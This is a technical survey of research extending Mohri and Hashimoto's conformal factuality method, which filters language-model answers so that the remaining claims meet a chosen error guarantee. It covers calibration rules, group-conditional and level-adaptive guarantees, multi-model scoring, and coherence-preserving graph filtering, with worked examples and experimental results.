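# Research building on Mohri and Hashimoto's conformal factuality guarantees

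## How Mohri and Hashimoto's method works and what it left unsolved

Conformal factuality deletes doubtful statements from a language model's answer until what remains is free of error with a probability that the user chooses. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) introduced it in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* because language models write fluent text that mixes true and false statements, and the wording gives no clue which is which. Other remedies, such as giving the model documents to answer from, make errors rarer but don't quantify how many are left. With conformal factuality, a user who sets the target at 90% should get answers of which, on average, at least nine in ten contain no false statement. The procedure only removes statements and never corrects them, and a strict target can remove nearly the whole answer.

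The statistics come from conformal prediction, a method that uses labelled examples to set a threshold so that a stated error rate holds for new cases of the same kind. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain it with an image classifier. Given a photograph of a fox squirrel, the classifier returns a list of possible labels, and calibration makes the list long enough to include the right label 90% of the time. This works for any classifier, though a poor one produces lists too long to be useful. For years the method was hard to extend to free text, because the list of all texts that might be the right answer is far too large to compute or read.

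### An answer as a set of possible truths

Mohri and Hashimoto got around this by defining correctness as entailment. A text y is correct if some reference y\* entails it (y\* ⇒ y), meaning that y must be true if y\* is. The reference can be a known answer, the Wikipedia pages on the topic, or every fact a Google search can find.

Take the question of where Abraham Lincoln was born, with "Sinking Spring Farm, Hodgenville, Kentucky" as the reference. The answer "Kentucky" is correct, because the reference entails it. But any other farm or town in Kentucky would entail it too. So one can read the short answer as standing for the whole set of statements that entail it:

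E(y) = {y′ : y′ ⇒ y}

The text y is then correct exactly when E(y) contains y\*. Conformal prediction supplies sets that contain the truth with a chosen probability, and here each text determines its own set, so nobody has to write the set out. Vaguer texts have larger sets. For example, "The United States" covers more birthplaces than "Kentucky". Deleting claims from an answer enlarges its set, just as adding labels enlarges a classifier's list. An empty answer always counts as correct because any statement entails a text that claims nothing, which is logically sound but awkward in practice.

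The definition also doesn't specify who judges entailment. The theory allows experts, crowd workers or an automated fact-checker, but the guarantee is then about their judgments, which may be wrong.

### Splitting, scoring, deleting, merging

A language model first splits the answer into claims, which are single statements that can each be checked separately. A biography that opens with Lincoln's birthplace, his office and the reason for his fame yields three claims. A scoring function then gives each claim a claim score, which estimates how likely it is to be true. The filter deletes every claim that scores below a threshold, and a language model merges the remaining claims into readable prose. Mohri and Hashimoto used GPT-4 throughout and prompted it to use only the supplied claims when merging.

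Frequency scoring was Mohri and Hashimoto's best method for scoring claims. GPT-4 answers the same question five more times, at a temperature that lets its answers vary, then checks whether each new answer supports, contradicts or has no bearing on each original claim. The more often a claim recurs, the higher its score. The method assumes that a model tends to repeat correct claims and vary made-up ones, so a misconception that recurs in all five answers scores as high as a fact. Another method, which takes less computation, asks GPT-4 to rate its confidence in each claim from 0 to 1. Mohri and Hashimoto used these ratings to break ties. The guarantee would hold even for random scores, but the filter would then remove true claims as readily as false ones.

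### The calibration rule

The method sets the threshold using a calibration set of n questions and the model's answers, in which people have labelled every claim true or false. For each answer, r is the score of the highest-scored false claim, which is the level above which a threshold would have removed every false claim from that answer. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) states the rule in this form; the original definition is more general and reduces to it. An answer without false claims gets the lowest possible r because it needs no filtering.

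Let α be the error level, the largest accepted probability that a filtered answer contains a false claim. The threshold is the k-th smallest of the n values of r, where

k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose there are nine calibration answers, and their highest-scored false claims have scores 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.55, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90. With α = 0.2, k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth value, 0.70, becomes the threshold. A new answer arrives with four claims, scored 0.95, 0.80, 0.65 and 0.30. The filter keeps the first two. Other error levels give other results for the same answer:

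| Error level α | k | Threshold | Scores of the claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 7 | 0.60 | 0.95, 0.80, 0.65 |
| 0.20 | 8 | 0.70 | 0.95, 0.80 |
| 0.10 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 0.05 | 10 | none exists | none |

In the last row, the rule requires the tenth value, but there are only nine. Nine examples are too few to support a 95% guarantee unless the method deletes everything. In general, α must be at least 1/(n+1) to avoid this.

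The guarantee itself reads:

1−α ≤ P(no false claim kept) ≤ 1−α + 1/(n+1)

The method's proof assumes only exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration cases and the new case would not change their joint distribution. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) informally describes an exchangeable sequence as one that is equally likely to appear in any order. Questions drawn independently from one source are exchangeable, and so are questions drawn without replacement from a fixed pool.

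If someone also labelled the new answer and found its highest-scored false claim, there would be ten values of r instead of nine. If every order is equally likely, the new value is equally likely to hold any of the ten ranks. It lies below the eighth of the nine calibration values exactly when it ranks among the lowest eight of the ten, which has probability 8/10. In that case every false claim in the new answer scores below the threshold, and the filter removes them all. For general n the probability is k/(n+1). Because k is (n+1)(1−α) rounded up, this is at least 1−α and exceeds it by less than 1/(n+1). The argument does not depend on the language model, the subject or the quality of the scores.

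The lower bound requires only this. The upper bound, which shows that the filter is no stricter than necessary, also requires the converse, that the filtered answer contains an error whenever the new r is above the threshold. Mohri and Hashimoto ensure this with a condition called nestedness, under which raising the threshold can only enlarge the set E(y). Nestedness holds if the merged text is true exactly when all its claims are true. Assuming this about merged text also saves a great deal of labelling, because annotators can judge each claim once instead of judging a new merged text at every threshold.

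The upper bound also requires the values of r to be distinct. Adding a little random noise to the claim scores breaks most ties, but answers with no false claims all share the lowest value. The upper bound is therefore not useful when the model is already right more often than the target rate. In that case the filter removes nothing, which is why the plots of achieved against target factuality in the 2024 paper start at GPT-4's unfiltered level.

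### What the experiments found

Mohri and Hashimoto tested their method on GPT-4 in the winter of 2023–24. They took the first 50 inputs from each of three datasets: FActScore, which asks for short biographies; Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries; and MATH, a set of mathematics problems. They labelled the claims by hand because they had found extensive errors in earlier crowd-sourced labels, and they used Google to check their labels. They counted factual and subjective claims as true, and false or unverifiable claims as errors.

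With frequency scoring, the share of FActScore biographies with no errors rose from about 25% to about 80%, and about half of the claims survived. On Natural Questions, a gain of about 15 percentage points required removing a quarter of the claims, while a similar gain on MATH required removing only a tenth. These figures come from the results section of the conference version. Its introduction gives a starting point of 30% for FActScore and increases from 78% to 93% for Natural Questions and from 75% to 95% for MATH, so all of these figures are best read as approximate.

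The amount the filter removed varied widely between answers. At the 80% target, it removed the birth details and a claim about award nominations from the biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, but kept nearly everything else. It reduced the biography of Zelma Wilson to one sentence, which said she was an American architect. It removed the whole biography of a Colombian high jumper, leaving only an admission of uncertainty and advice to use a search engine. In one MATH problem, GPT-4 had to add three powers of the imaginary unit i and got one of them wrong. The filter removed the faulty step and the wrong total, leaving a partial solution with one power still to work out.

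Mohri and Hashimoto also tried a weaker guarantee, which requires only a set fraction of the retained claims to be true (70% for FActScore, for example). This allowed the method to keep few additional claims.

To test the guarantee, Mohri and Hashimoto randomly split each set of 50 answers into 25 for calibration and 25 for testing, and repeated this 1,000 times. Average factuality followed the target closely, but individual splits varied, with a standard deviation of about 0.09 across calibration draws. A user who calibrates once on 25 answers and keeps the threshold may well get 70% or 90% factuality when the target was 80%.

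The theory predicts a spread of about this size. Angelopoulos and Bates explain that the success rate for a fixed set of n calibration examples follows a Beta(n+1−l, l) distribution, where l is (n+1)α rounded down. For n = 25 and α = 0.2, its standard deviation is about 0.08, before any noise from the small test set. They recommend about 1,000 calibration examples, which at a 90% target usually keeps the rate between 88% and 92%. Needing that many hand-labelled answers weakens Mohri and Hashimoto's selling point that their method needs very few.

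Mohri and Hashimoto's experiments did not test whether GPT-4 introduced errors while merging the claims left after filtering. The filtered answers were scored by the labels already attached to the claims, so such errors would not have shown up.

Models have improved over several generations since GPT-4, but the trade-off between reliability and content remains. When Rehman and Yeh applied the same rule to answers from GPT-6 Luna in October 2026, stricter targets left fewer claims and more empty answers.

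### Four open problems

The guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds only on average over all questions, and Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, found that filtered answers were wrong more often when their subjects were probably rare in the model's training data. The filter deletes many true claims along with the false ones, a loss that Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, trace partly to a single threshold that depends on the one highest-scored falsehood in each calibration answer. It judges each claim in isolation, which is good enough for biographies but, according to *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026), fails for reasoning, where a statement needs support from the steps before it. And the calibration data must closely match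 the questions that come up in use, because the guarantee does not survive a shift between the two, as Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*

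## Guarantees for particular kinds of question

To measure how error rates differ between subjects under a marginal guarantee, Cherian and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo write short biographies of people with Wikipedia pages. They sorted the people into five bands by how many views each page received in January 2023, from over a million down to fewer than 100. Then they calibrated Mohri and Hashimoto's single threshold on 5,890 biographies, tested it on 2,500 others, and repeated this for 200 random splits. The error rate varied between bands and was higher for people with little-read pages. The two least-read bands hold only about a fifth of the biographies, so lower error rates in the other bands can offset theirs in the average.

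### Why no method can cover every question

The ideal remedy would be a guarantee for each individual question x:

P(no false claim kept | question is x) ≥ 1−α, for every x

Without assumptions about the data, no useful method can provide a guarantee for each individual question. A particular question rarely occurs twice, so the calibration set contains no direct evidence about it. The question might belong to a small group that the model nearly always gets wrong, and no finite sample can rule that out. One could assume that similar questions have similar error rates, but the guarantee would then depend on how accurate that assumption is.

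*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) concludes that such coverage is impossible "in any meaningful sense". *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) credits Vovk and colleagues with the precise result that, when the features of a case vary continuously, any method with this guarantee must return trivial prediction sets. In conformal factuality, the set that admits everything corresponds to the empty answer, so a filter that met the guarantee for every question would return almost nothing.

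### A threshold that depends on the question

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, found a middle course, which Cherian and colleagues later applied to language models. Let C be 1 if the filtered answer contains no false claim and 0 if it does, and let X stand for the features of the question and the answer. Exact coverage for every question is equivalent to

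E[f(X) · (C − (1−α))] = 0, for every function f

A compromise is to require this only for functions f in a class F that the user chooses in advance. If F contains only constants, the equation reduces to the marginal guarantee. For an f that equals 1 for questions in some group G and 0 for all others, the equation becomes P(C = 1 | X in G) = 1−α. This is a group-conditional guarantee, which holds separately within each named group.

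To achieve this, Gibbs and colleagues replace the single threshold with a function g(x) from the class F and fit it by quantile regression. Ordinary regression estimates an average, whereas quantile regression estimates the level below which a chosen share of outcomes fall. It does so by minimising the pinball loss. For a calibration answer whose highest-scored false claim has score r, the loss is

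(1−α)(r − g) if r is above g, and α(g − r) if r is below g

At α = 0.1, a threshold that is too low incurs nine times the loss of one that is too high by the same amount. A small increase in g reduces the loss on every answer with r above g, at rate 1−α, and increases the loss on every answer with r below g, at rate α. The two effects balance when a share α of the answers has r above g. A constant g chosen this way is essentially Mohri and Hashimoto's threshold.

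Gibbs and colleagues found in simulations that fitting the regression to the calibration answers alone can miss the target badly. They therefore add the new question to the regression, with a trial value in place of its unknown r. The threshold is the largest trial value that the fitted function still reaches. Including the new question serves the same purpose as the n+1 in the original calibration rule. A randomised version hits the target exactly instead of slightly exceeding it.

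When the groups don't overlap, the regression fits a separate constant for each group using only that group's calibration answers, so the result is roughly one threshold per group. Suppose that five of the nine calibration answers in the earlier example are about famous people, with r values of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40, and four are about obscure people, with values of 0.55, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90. At α = 0.3, the shared threshold was 0.60. Separate calibration gives 0.40 for famous people and 0.90 for obscure ones. As a result, a claim that scores 0.50 is now kept in a famous person's biography, and one that scores 0.80 is now removed from an obscure person's.

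Separate thresholds for separate groups are an older idea, known as Mondrian conformal prediction. The regression also handles groups that overlap, and numerical features such as the length of a question. It needs enough data in each group, though. Without randomisation, the success rate within a group can exceed the target by as much as

(number of groups) / ((n+1) × the group's share of all questions)

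With five groups and 5,890 calibration answers, this is about 1 percentage point for a group with 8.7% of the questions, but nearly 6 points for a group with 1.5%. The surplus reliability makes answers shorter, because the filter removes more claims. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) tested the method on other prediction tasks, where the equivalent effect is larger prediction sets, and found the sets significantly larger than optimal, partly because of the stronger guarantee.

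In return, the guarantee still holds under some changes in what people ask. For example, questions about obscure people can become more common, as long as obscure people were a named group and the answers within each group stay as they were. The guarantee may not hold under a change that nobody anticipated when choosing F.

On the biographies, Cherian and colleagues found that the conditional method held the error rate close to the target regardless of the page's popularity. It retained more claims about widely read subjects and fewer about obscure ones. The even error rate across the five popularity bands is an experimental result. The theorem does not strictly guarantee the rate in each band, because the threshold in this test was a cubic function of the page's view count.

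### Lowering the promise to keep the text

Cherian and colleagues introduced level-adaptive prediction to preserve more text when the model knows little about a topic, which evening out errors across kinds of question does not do. The method sets a target for how much of each answer to keep and lets the guaranteed probability of correctness vary.

Their example is the question "How often is a shingles vaccine required?" GPT-3.5-Turbo answered that doctors typically recommend the vaccine for adults aged 50 and older, in two doses two to six months apart, that people currently receive it once in their lifetime, and that the user should consult a healthcare provider. At a fixed level of 90%, Mohri and Hashimoto's method removed nearly all of this answer. The adaptive method kept almost all of it, but guaranteed only a 63% chance that it contained no false claims. The two methods also scored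 claims differently, so the lower level does not account for all of the difference. A 63% guarantee is weak for medical advice, since more than a third of answers with that label would contain an error. Later work has objected to adjustable levels of this kind.

To choose the level α, Cherian and colleagues first ran the filter on held-out answers at many values of α. For each answer, they recorded the smallest α at which at least 70% of the claims survived, both at that value and at every larger one. They then fitted a second quantile regression to predict this α from features of the question and answer. They used the 0.85 quantile, so that roughly 85% of new answers should keep at least 70% of their claims. Finally, they fitted the threshold on fresh calibration data, using each answer's predicted α in the pinball loss.

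The last step keeps the varying promises honest. For any group G and any narrow range I of error levels, the method satisfies

P(no false claim kept | α(X) in I, X in G) = E[1−α(X) | α(X) in I, X in G]

So among medication questions with promises between 70% and 75%, between 70% and 75% of the filtered answers will be free of false claims, on average over calibration sets. (The introduction to the 2024 paper prints α on the right-hand side, but its Theorem 3.2 gives 1−α.)

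This works only if the class F includes functions of the promised level. If F contains only constants, the average promise matches the average success rate, but a particular promise may be unrelated to the actual rate. Cherian and colleagues simulated this case and found no correlation between promised and actual rates. When they added α(X) to the class, the two matched again. A richer class gives a finer guarantee, but it can slow the computation and reduce retention, the share of claims kept.

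### Learning better claim scores

The other way to keep more of the text is to improve the scores, so that fewer true claims fall below the threshold. Cherian and colleagues do this with conditional boosting, which learns a weighted mix of several claim scores. For the medical questions, they mixed four scores: the frequency score, the model's stated confidence, the claim's position in the answer, and the probability the model assigns to the token "T" when asked to mark the claim true or false.

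The best weights keep the most claims in held-out answers. Gradient descent can search for them only if the number of claims kept changes smoothly with the weights. Each claim is either kept or removed, so the number changes in jumps. Cherian and colleagues therefore replace the hard cutoff with a smooth S-shaped curve.

The threshold is harder to handle because it changes whenever the scores do. A single threshold equals the r of one calibration answer. A small enough change in the weights doesn't change which answer this is, so the threshold changes by the same amount as that answer's r. In the regression, the fitted function passes exactly through the r values of a handful of answers, and solving a small set of linear equations gives the threshold from those values. Differentiating these equations shows how the threshold changes with the weights. To save time, the experiments used an approximation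 that leaves the new question out of this step. The final calibration uses separate data, so a poor approximation causes more text to be removed but doesn't affect the guarantee.

An earlier method by Stutz and colleagues optimised scores in a similar way, but only under the marginal guarantee. In a simulation by Cherian and colleagues, it sometimes produced shorter prediction intervals than boosting through the conditional threshold, but its coverage was extremely poor on the noisiest cases. Boosting through the conditional threshold kept coverage on those cases almost exactly on target.

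### Results on medical questions and biographies

The medical experiment used MedLFQA, a collection of four sets of health questions with reference answers. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered the questions, and GPT-4o split the answers into claims. Cherian and colleagues used 1,421 questions to learn the score weights and the level function. They randomly split the remaining questions 100 times, each time using 2,354 for calibration and 500 for testing.

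At α = 0.1, with no false claims allowed, mean retention was 39% with boosted scores and 24% with the frequency score alone. This is a large relative gain, but the filter still deleted about three in five claims. When Cherian and colleagues aimed for 70% retention instead, most answers in every subset reached it. The guaranteed probabilities ran from about 50% to 85%, and the success rates matched them closely. The lower end of that range is partly a design choice, because they capped the predicted α at 0.5. Boosting also raised the guaranteed probabilities for the same amount of retained text.

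For biographies, Cherian and colleagues took 8,516 names from Wikipedia and found that the claim scores predicted truth less well than on the medical questions. If they had allowed no false claims, the adaptive method could rarely have guaranteed more than a 50% probability that an answer was acceptable. They therefore accepted biographies with up to three false claims, and aimed to retain 80% of the text. The proof still holds under this looser standard because it covers any measure of harm that is zero for an empty answer and never falls when claims are added. The guaranteed and observed rates again agreed. Cherian and colleagues suggest tolerating some errors in this way for low-stakes requests, such as holiday recommendations.

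Language models produced the truth labels in both experiments. For the biographies, a model checked each claim against retrieved Wikipedia passages. For the medical questions, GPT-3.5-Turbo judged whether the reference answers supported claims from answers it had written itself, and models had also written many of the reference answers. The guarantee therefore applies to the labelling model's verdicts, and a true claim that a reference answer omits can count as an error. The close match between promised and achieved rates doesn't show whether the labels are correct, because both rates depend on them.

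### Many groups, or none named in advance

The five popularity bands are based on one feature and do not overlap. Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, studied the harder case in which a person belongs to many groups at once. They took 8,541 people from the Natural Questions dataset and formed 77 groups from Wikidata attributes, such as sex, and from pairs of attributes. They generated the biographies with Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B.

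Standard conformal methods met their targets almost exactly over the whole dataset, but within groups the success rate missed the target by up to 0.1 on average, so a group with an 80% target could have a success rate of 70% or 90%. Liu and Wu tested quantile regression with group membership as a feature, and a method that repeatedly finds the group with the worst error, weighted by size, and recalibrates the threshold for its members. Both reduced the group errors for each model and each claim score. The gains were smaller than when Liu and Wu calibrated the probabilities of individual claims, where group information sometimes cut the error tenfold. They suggest that the smaller calibration set may be one reason, since each biography provides many claims but only one r.

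All these methods require someone to name the groups or features. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) instead used the prompt's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A small neural network predicts from the embedding how much uncertainty the filter can tolerate for that prompt. They divide each claim's uncertainty score by this prediction and apply one ordinary conformal threshold to the results. Because they train the network on separate data, the marginal guarantee holds however poor the network's predictions are, but there is no guarantee for any particular kind of prompt.

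They tested this on eight categories of prompt, such as cities, books and historical events, with 300 prompts in each. GPT-4o labelled the claims. At an 80% target, a single threshold gave Gemma 3 12B a success rate of 65% on artworks and 88% on movies, while the prompt-dependent method gave 81% and 80%. The table gives the average distance from the target across the eight categories, in percentage points.

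| Method | Needs category labels | Mistral 7B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | No | 3.60 | 6.45 |
| Prompt-dependent threshold | No | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Conditional boosting | Yes | 1.63 | 2.12 |
| Separate threshold per category | Yes | 0.33 | 0.50 |

When the categories are known, simply calibrating each one separately works best. Conditional boosting overshot the target, with success rates above 80% in every category. The prompt-dependent method is useful when nobody can label incoming questions by category, though its results varied more between random splits than the results from a single threshold.

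With Mistral and Gemma, all four methods removed between about 79% and 93% of claims, depending on the category. The prompt-dependent filter kept an average of 3.73 claims per Mistral answer, compared with 3.66 for the single threshold, and both discarded about 82% of the correct claims. Rubashevskii and colleagues made the filter fairer between categories, but it still deleted about as much as before.

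### Other targets for the same calibration

Calibration can also control quantities other than the chance of any false claim. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) mainly uses it to decide how far a newly optimised AI policy may depart from one already known to be safe, but a related experiment on Cherian and colleagues' medical data limits the average share of kept claims that are false. Deleting a true claim can raise this share, so stricter filtering is not always safer and standard conformal risk control no longer applies. The paper's extension starts from the strictest threshold and relaxes it only as long as the estimated risk stays within the limit. It met the target at every level tested and kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives, although its guarantee is marginal and includes an extra error term that depends on how stable the calibration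 is. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses calibration to limit what a summary leaves out. The method scores each sentence of a document for importance and sets the threshold low enough that, with a chosen probability, the summary keeps a chosen share of the important sentences. With both set at 80% and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the scorer, it removed 37% of the sentences in corporate earnings calls but only 14% in conversations between doctors and patients, where the labels marked most sentences as important. The guarantee applies only to sentences copied verbatim, so it no longer holds if a language model rewrites them into smoother prose.

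## Judging claims together instead of one at a time

Even with separate thresholds for each group and better scores, a claim stays if its own score passes a cutoff, regardless of what else the answer contains. But an answer with thirty claims that are each likely to be true is more likely to include an error than an answer with three, and one claim in an argument may be worthless without another.

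### A running product of scores

Noh and colleagues object that earlier methods calibrate only on each answer's highest-scored false claim. If the scoring model overrates that claim, the answer's r is too high. If this happens in enough answers, the threshold rises for every answer, and the filter deletes many true claims. Cherian and colleagues' regression has the same weakness because it fits its thresholds to the same r values.

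Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference (MACI), proposed by Noh and colleagues, ranks claims from highest to lowest score and multiplies the scores in that order, keeping claims as long as the product stays at or above a cutoff. Scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.50 give products of 0.95, 0.855, 0.684 and 0.342, so a cutoff of 0.6 keeps three claims. If the scores were true probabilities and the claims were independent, 0.684 would be the probability that all three are true. The number of claims therefore affects which ones are kept. Ten claims scored 0.95 would all pass a single-claim threshold of 0.9, but their product is just under 0.6, so the 0.6 cutoff keeps only nine.

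To avoid being stricter than necessary, MACI sometimes keeps the next claim too, at random. In the example, it keeps the fourth claim with probability (0.684 − 0.6) / (0.684 − 0.342), or about 25%. This lowers the average probability of an error-free text from 0.684 to exactly 0.6.

Real scores are not true probabilities, so MACI calibrates the cutoff. For each labelled answer, it finds the lowest cutoff that leaves no false claim, then takes a quantile of these values as before. The guarantee requires exchangeability, but not independent claims or accurate scores. Apart from the random step, the lowest safe cutoff still depends on the highest-scored false claim, because it lies just above the product at that claim's place in the ranking. If the third claim in the example were false, the answer would contribute about 0.684 instead of 0.80. Claims ranked above the false one now have some influence,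 which only partly answers the original complaint.

An appendix to the paper describes a different computation, which multiplies together one minus each claim's score, starting from the lowest-scored claim. The two rules can keep different claims, and it is unclear which rule produced the results.

MACI calibrates a separate cutoff for each group of questions. One grouping sorts medical questions by whether the user wants information, an interpretation of a symptom or advice on what to do. Another is based on the risk of false claims, estimated from the wording. Long answers, numbers and words such as "always" or "cure" raise the estimate, and phrases such as "according to" lower it. When Noh and colleagues split the data into 24 groups, each group's success rate averaged close to the target but varied a lot between runs because each group had few calibration answers.

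Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3 each estimate the probability that a claim is true, and MACI scores the claim with a weighted average of the three estimates. The weights are chosen to minimise the share of false claims that pass while still letting through a set share of true ones. The three models tend to miss different false claims, so one model's estimate can offset another's error.

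### How much more text survives

Noh and colleagues evaluated MACI on three datasets, using 1,500 answers from each for calibration and 500 for testing. They took the medical answers (MedLFQA) and Wikipedia biographies (WikiBio) from Cherian and colleagues' data. The third dataset, ExpertQA, contains questions from specialists in 32 fields, who also checked the answers. The table gives retention at a 90% target.

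| Dataset | Claims per answer | Mohri and Hashimoto | Cherian and colleagues, fixed level | MACI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedLFQA | 17 | 2% | 31% | 50% |
| WikiBio | 27 | 1% | 11% | 25% |
| ExpertQA | 6 | 13% | 17% | 15% |

On the medical questions, MACI kept half of the text, while a single threshold kept almost nothing. On the biographies, MACI deleted three quarters of the text. Its advantage disappeared on ExpertQA, the only one of the three datasets labeled by human experts. Cherian and colleagues' method kept 17% of the text there, but its success rate was only 85%. The two older methods gave nearly the same ExpertQA results at targets of 80%, 90% and 95%, so both fell short at 95%. A correctly calibrated single threshold should not miss its target on average over 30 runs, so the miss suggests a problem in the set-up, such as many tied scores.

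The comparison also changes the scores along with the method, since both older methods used frequency scores and MACI used the three-model average. When Noh and colleagues gave all three methods the same frequency scores on the medical questions, MACI kept 49%, 46% and 36% of claims in the low-, medium- and high-risk groups, while Cherian and colleagues' method kept 41%, 39% and 22%. Most of MACI's advantage therefore came from the product and the group cutoffs, and the ensemble added at most five percentage points in any group.

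The 31% in the table isn't comparable to the 39% or 24% that Cherian and colleagues reported, because they used more calibration data, different random splits and, for the 39%, boosted scores. Noh and colleagues also found that the older method's success rate varied between types of medical question, from 86% to 93% at a 90% target, because its features described those types poorly. Adding question type to the regression would have given the older method a guarantee for each type too.

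Noh and colleagues also object that adjustable error levels do not suit medicine or law, where users need a fixed guarantee. They set the adaptive version of Cherian and colleagues' method to keep as much of each biography as MACI did. It kept 26% of claims with a 72% success rate, while MACI kept 28% with a 90% success rate. In its defence, level-adaptive prediction calibrates the lower probability and discloses it with each answer, so a 72% success rate is consistent with its guarantee if the stated levels average 72%. This is a good defence when readers can decide how far to trust an answer, but it doesn't help a hospital whose rules require 90% for every answer.

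### When a true step loses its support

Multiplying the scores doesn't account for how the claims relate to each other. Noh and colleagues tried showing the scoring models the full list of claims instead of one claim at a time, and the results barely changed. But they tested this on medical answers, where most claims can stand alone, so the finding may not hold for mathematical solutions, where the steps usually depend on each other.

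*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a problem about points on a straight line with two unknown coordinates, p and q. GPT-4 wrote two expressions for the slope, set them equal and correctly found that p = 8. It then made an arithmetic error and got q = −16.5 instead of −21.5. Filtering claim by claim removed the wrong value of q and the wrong total. It also removed the second expression for the slope but kept the next step, which sets the two expressions equal. That step is true, but a reader who sees only one of the expressions can't check it or build on it.

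Rubin-Toles and colleagues therefore require coherent factuality. An ordered list of claims is coherently factual if each claim can be deduced from the claims before it, the question, and a body of accepted facts. They leave "deduced" undefined because a step that is obvious to a mathematician may need explaining to a schoolchild, so in practice the annotators decide whether a claim follows.

### Filtering a graph of claims

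The method represents an answer as a dependency graph, in which each claim is a point and arrows run from claims to the claims that rest on them. A perfect graph would also show which claims follow from accepted facts, and filtering would need no statistics. The graphs that GPT-4o draws show only what each claim relies on. For the theory, such a graph is correct if it meets two conditions:

- Take any set of claims that includes everything its members rely on. If the set is coherently factual in some order, it must be so in every order that follows the arrows.
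- If such a set contains a fault, adding more claims must never repair it.

Subgraph filtering keeps the claims whose risk scores are at or below a threshold, then deletes any claim that has lost its support. Suppose claim B rests on A, C rests on B, and D stands alone, with risks of 0.1 for A, 0.5 for B, 0.2 for C and 0.3 for D. At a threshold of 0.3, A, C and D pass, but the filter drops C because B is missing. At 0.5, all four stay. Raising the threshold produces a series of longer and longer candidate texts. For each calibration answer, the method records the risk level at which a candidate first fails to be coherently factual, and it sets the threshold from these levels much as Mohri and Hashimoto do. The theorem gives the same lower and upper bounds as theirs, but for the probability that the filtered answer is coherently factual.

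The lower bound holds even if the graphs are wrong. A bad graph produces bad candidates, which annotators reject during calibration. The threshold then becomes stricter, so the filter removes more text to maintain the same reliability. Only the upper bound needs correct graphs. With a wrong graph, adding claims to a faulty candidate might make it sound, and the filter would then succeed more often than the calibration implies. The upper bound also assumes that every unfiltered answer contains an error.

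The protection against bad graphs depends on people judging the candidate texts directly, which is slow. Rubin-Toles and colleagues also used a faster scheme, in which annotators judge each claim once, assuming its supporting claims are true, and the graph determines which sets of claims count as coherent. Mistakes in the graph therefore carry over into these labels. On MATH, the set of competition problems, thresholds from these labels still met both bounds when people judged the filtered texts directly. On FELM, a set of reasoning problems in words, only the faster labels were available, and the calibration was somewhat off.

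### What coherence costs and what it buys

On MATH, subgraph filtering reached 90% coherent factuality while keeping close to 80% of the claims, and 85% while keeping nearly 90%. Before filtering, about 72% of GPT-4's solutions were free of errors. Claim-by-claim filtering missed the target for coherent factuality. Deleting unsupported claims afterward made the answers coherent, but it overshot the target and kept less text at a given setting. With subgraph filtering at a 90% target, 64% of the error-free outputs still contained the correct final answer, the same share as with claim-by-claim filtering.

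Scores can also use the graph. One version averages a claim's own risk with the median risk of the claims that depend on it, so a step is scored as less risky if those claims look sound. This version did best at strict targets, where it still kept at least 40% of the claims.

The most practical test was to give each filtered solution back to the model and ask it to fill in the gaps. At α = 0.05, the error rate fell from 28% to 10% with coherent filtering, but only to 26% with claim-by-claim filtering. The difference was much smaller at looser settings, with error rates of 11% against 17% at α = 0.10 and 14% against 19% at α = 0.15. Since the experiments used only about 50 calibration problems, the size of the advantage at any one setting is uncertain.

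The method's usefulness depends on the quality of its graphs. Rubin-Toles and colleagues checked ten graphs from GPT-4o and ten from Llama-3.1-70B. All ten of GPT-4o's met the definition, but only four of Llama's did. GPT-4o had trouble with long solutions containing many claims, which are the ones a reader would most want help with. Its graphs for biographies were nonsensical and contained loops, because facts about a person's life do not follow from one another.

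### Training scores through the graph

Frequency scores penalise unusual reasoning even when it is correct. Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026), in *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality*, describe a correct twelve-step solution based on Vieta's formulas, which relate an equation's coefficients to its roots. The model rarely chose this route when it solved the problem again, so key steps had a frequency of zero. The graph filter therefore removed all twelve steps, while filtering with a learned score kept nine.

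Learning such a score is harder than in Cherian and colleagues' conditional boosting, because whether a claim stays also depends on the claims that support it. Hittesdorf and colleagues extend the same kind of smoothing to the graph. They set a claim's chance of staying to a weighted geometric mean of its own chance and those of its supporting claims, so it falls towards zero if any of these claims is likely to be removed. They train a logistic regression on about 30 features, including frequency, position in the solution and measures of the graph's shape. They then use the learned score in the original filter, which keeps its original guarantee.

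They tested it on 202 MATH problems, with solutions by GPT-5-mini that averaged 7.3 claims. The largest relative gain was 141%, at a 97% target, where retention rose from 0.73 to 1.76 claims per problem. However, the success rate there was 96.6%, just below the target. At a 94% target, the learned score met the target and kept 3.56 claims instead of 1.74. With hand-made scores, the graph filter kept 3.33 claims at a 90% target, less than half of the total, so the 80% retention that Rubin-Toles and colleagues found does not hold for every model and set of problems. On FELM, where solutions are shorter, frequency worked fairly well and sometimes kept more text than the learned score.

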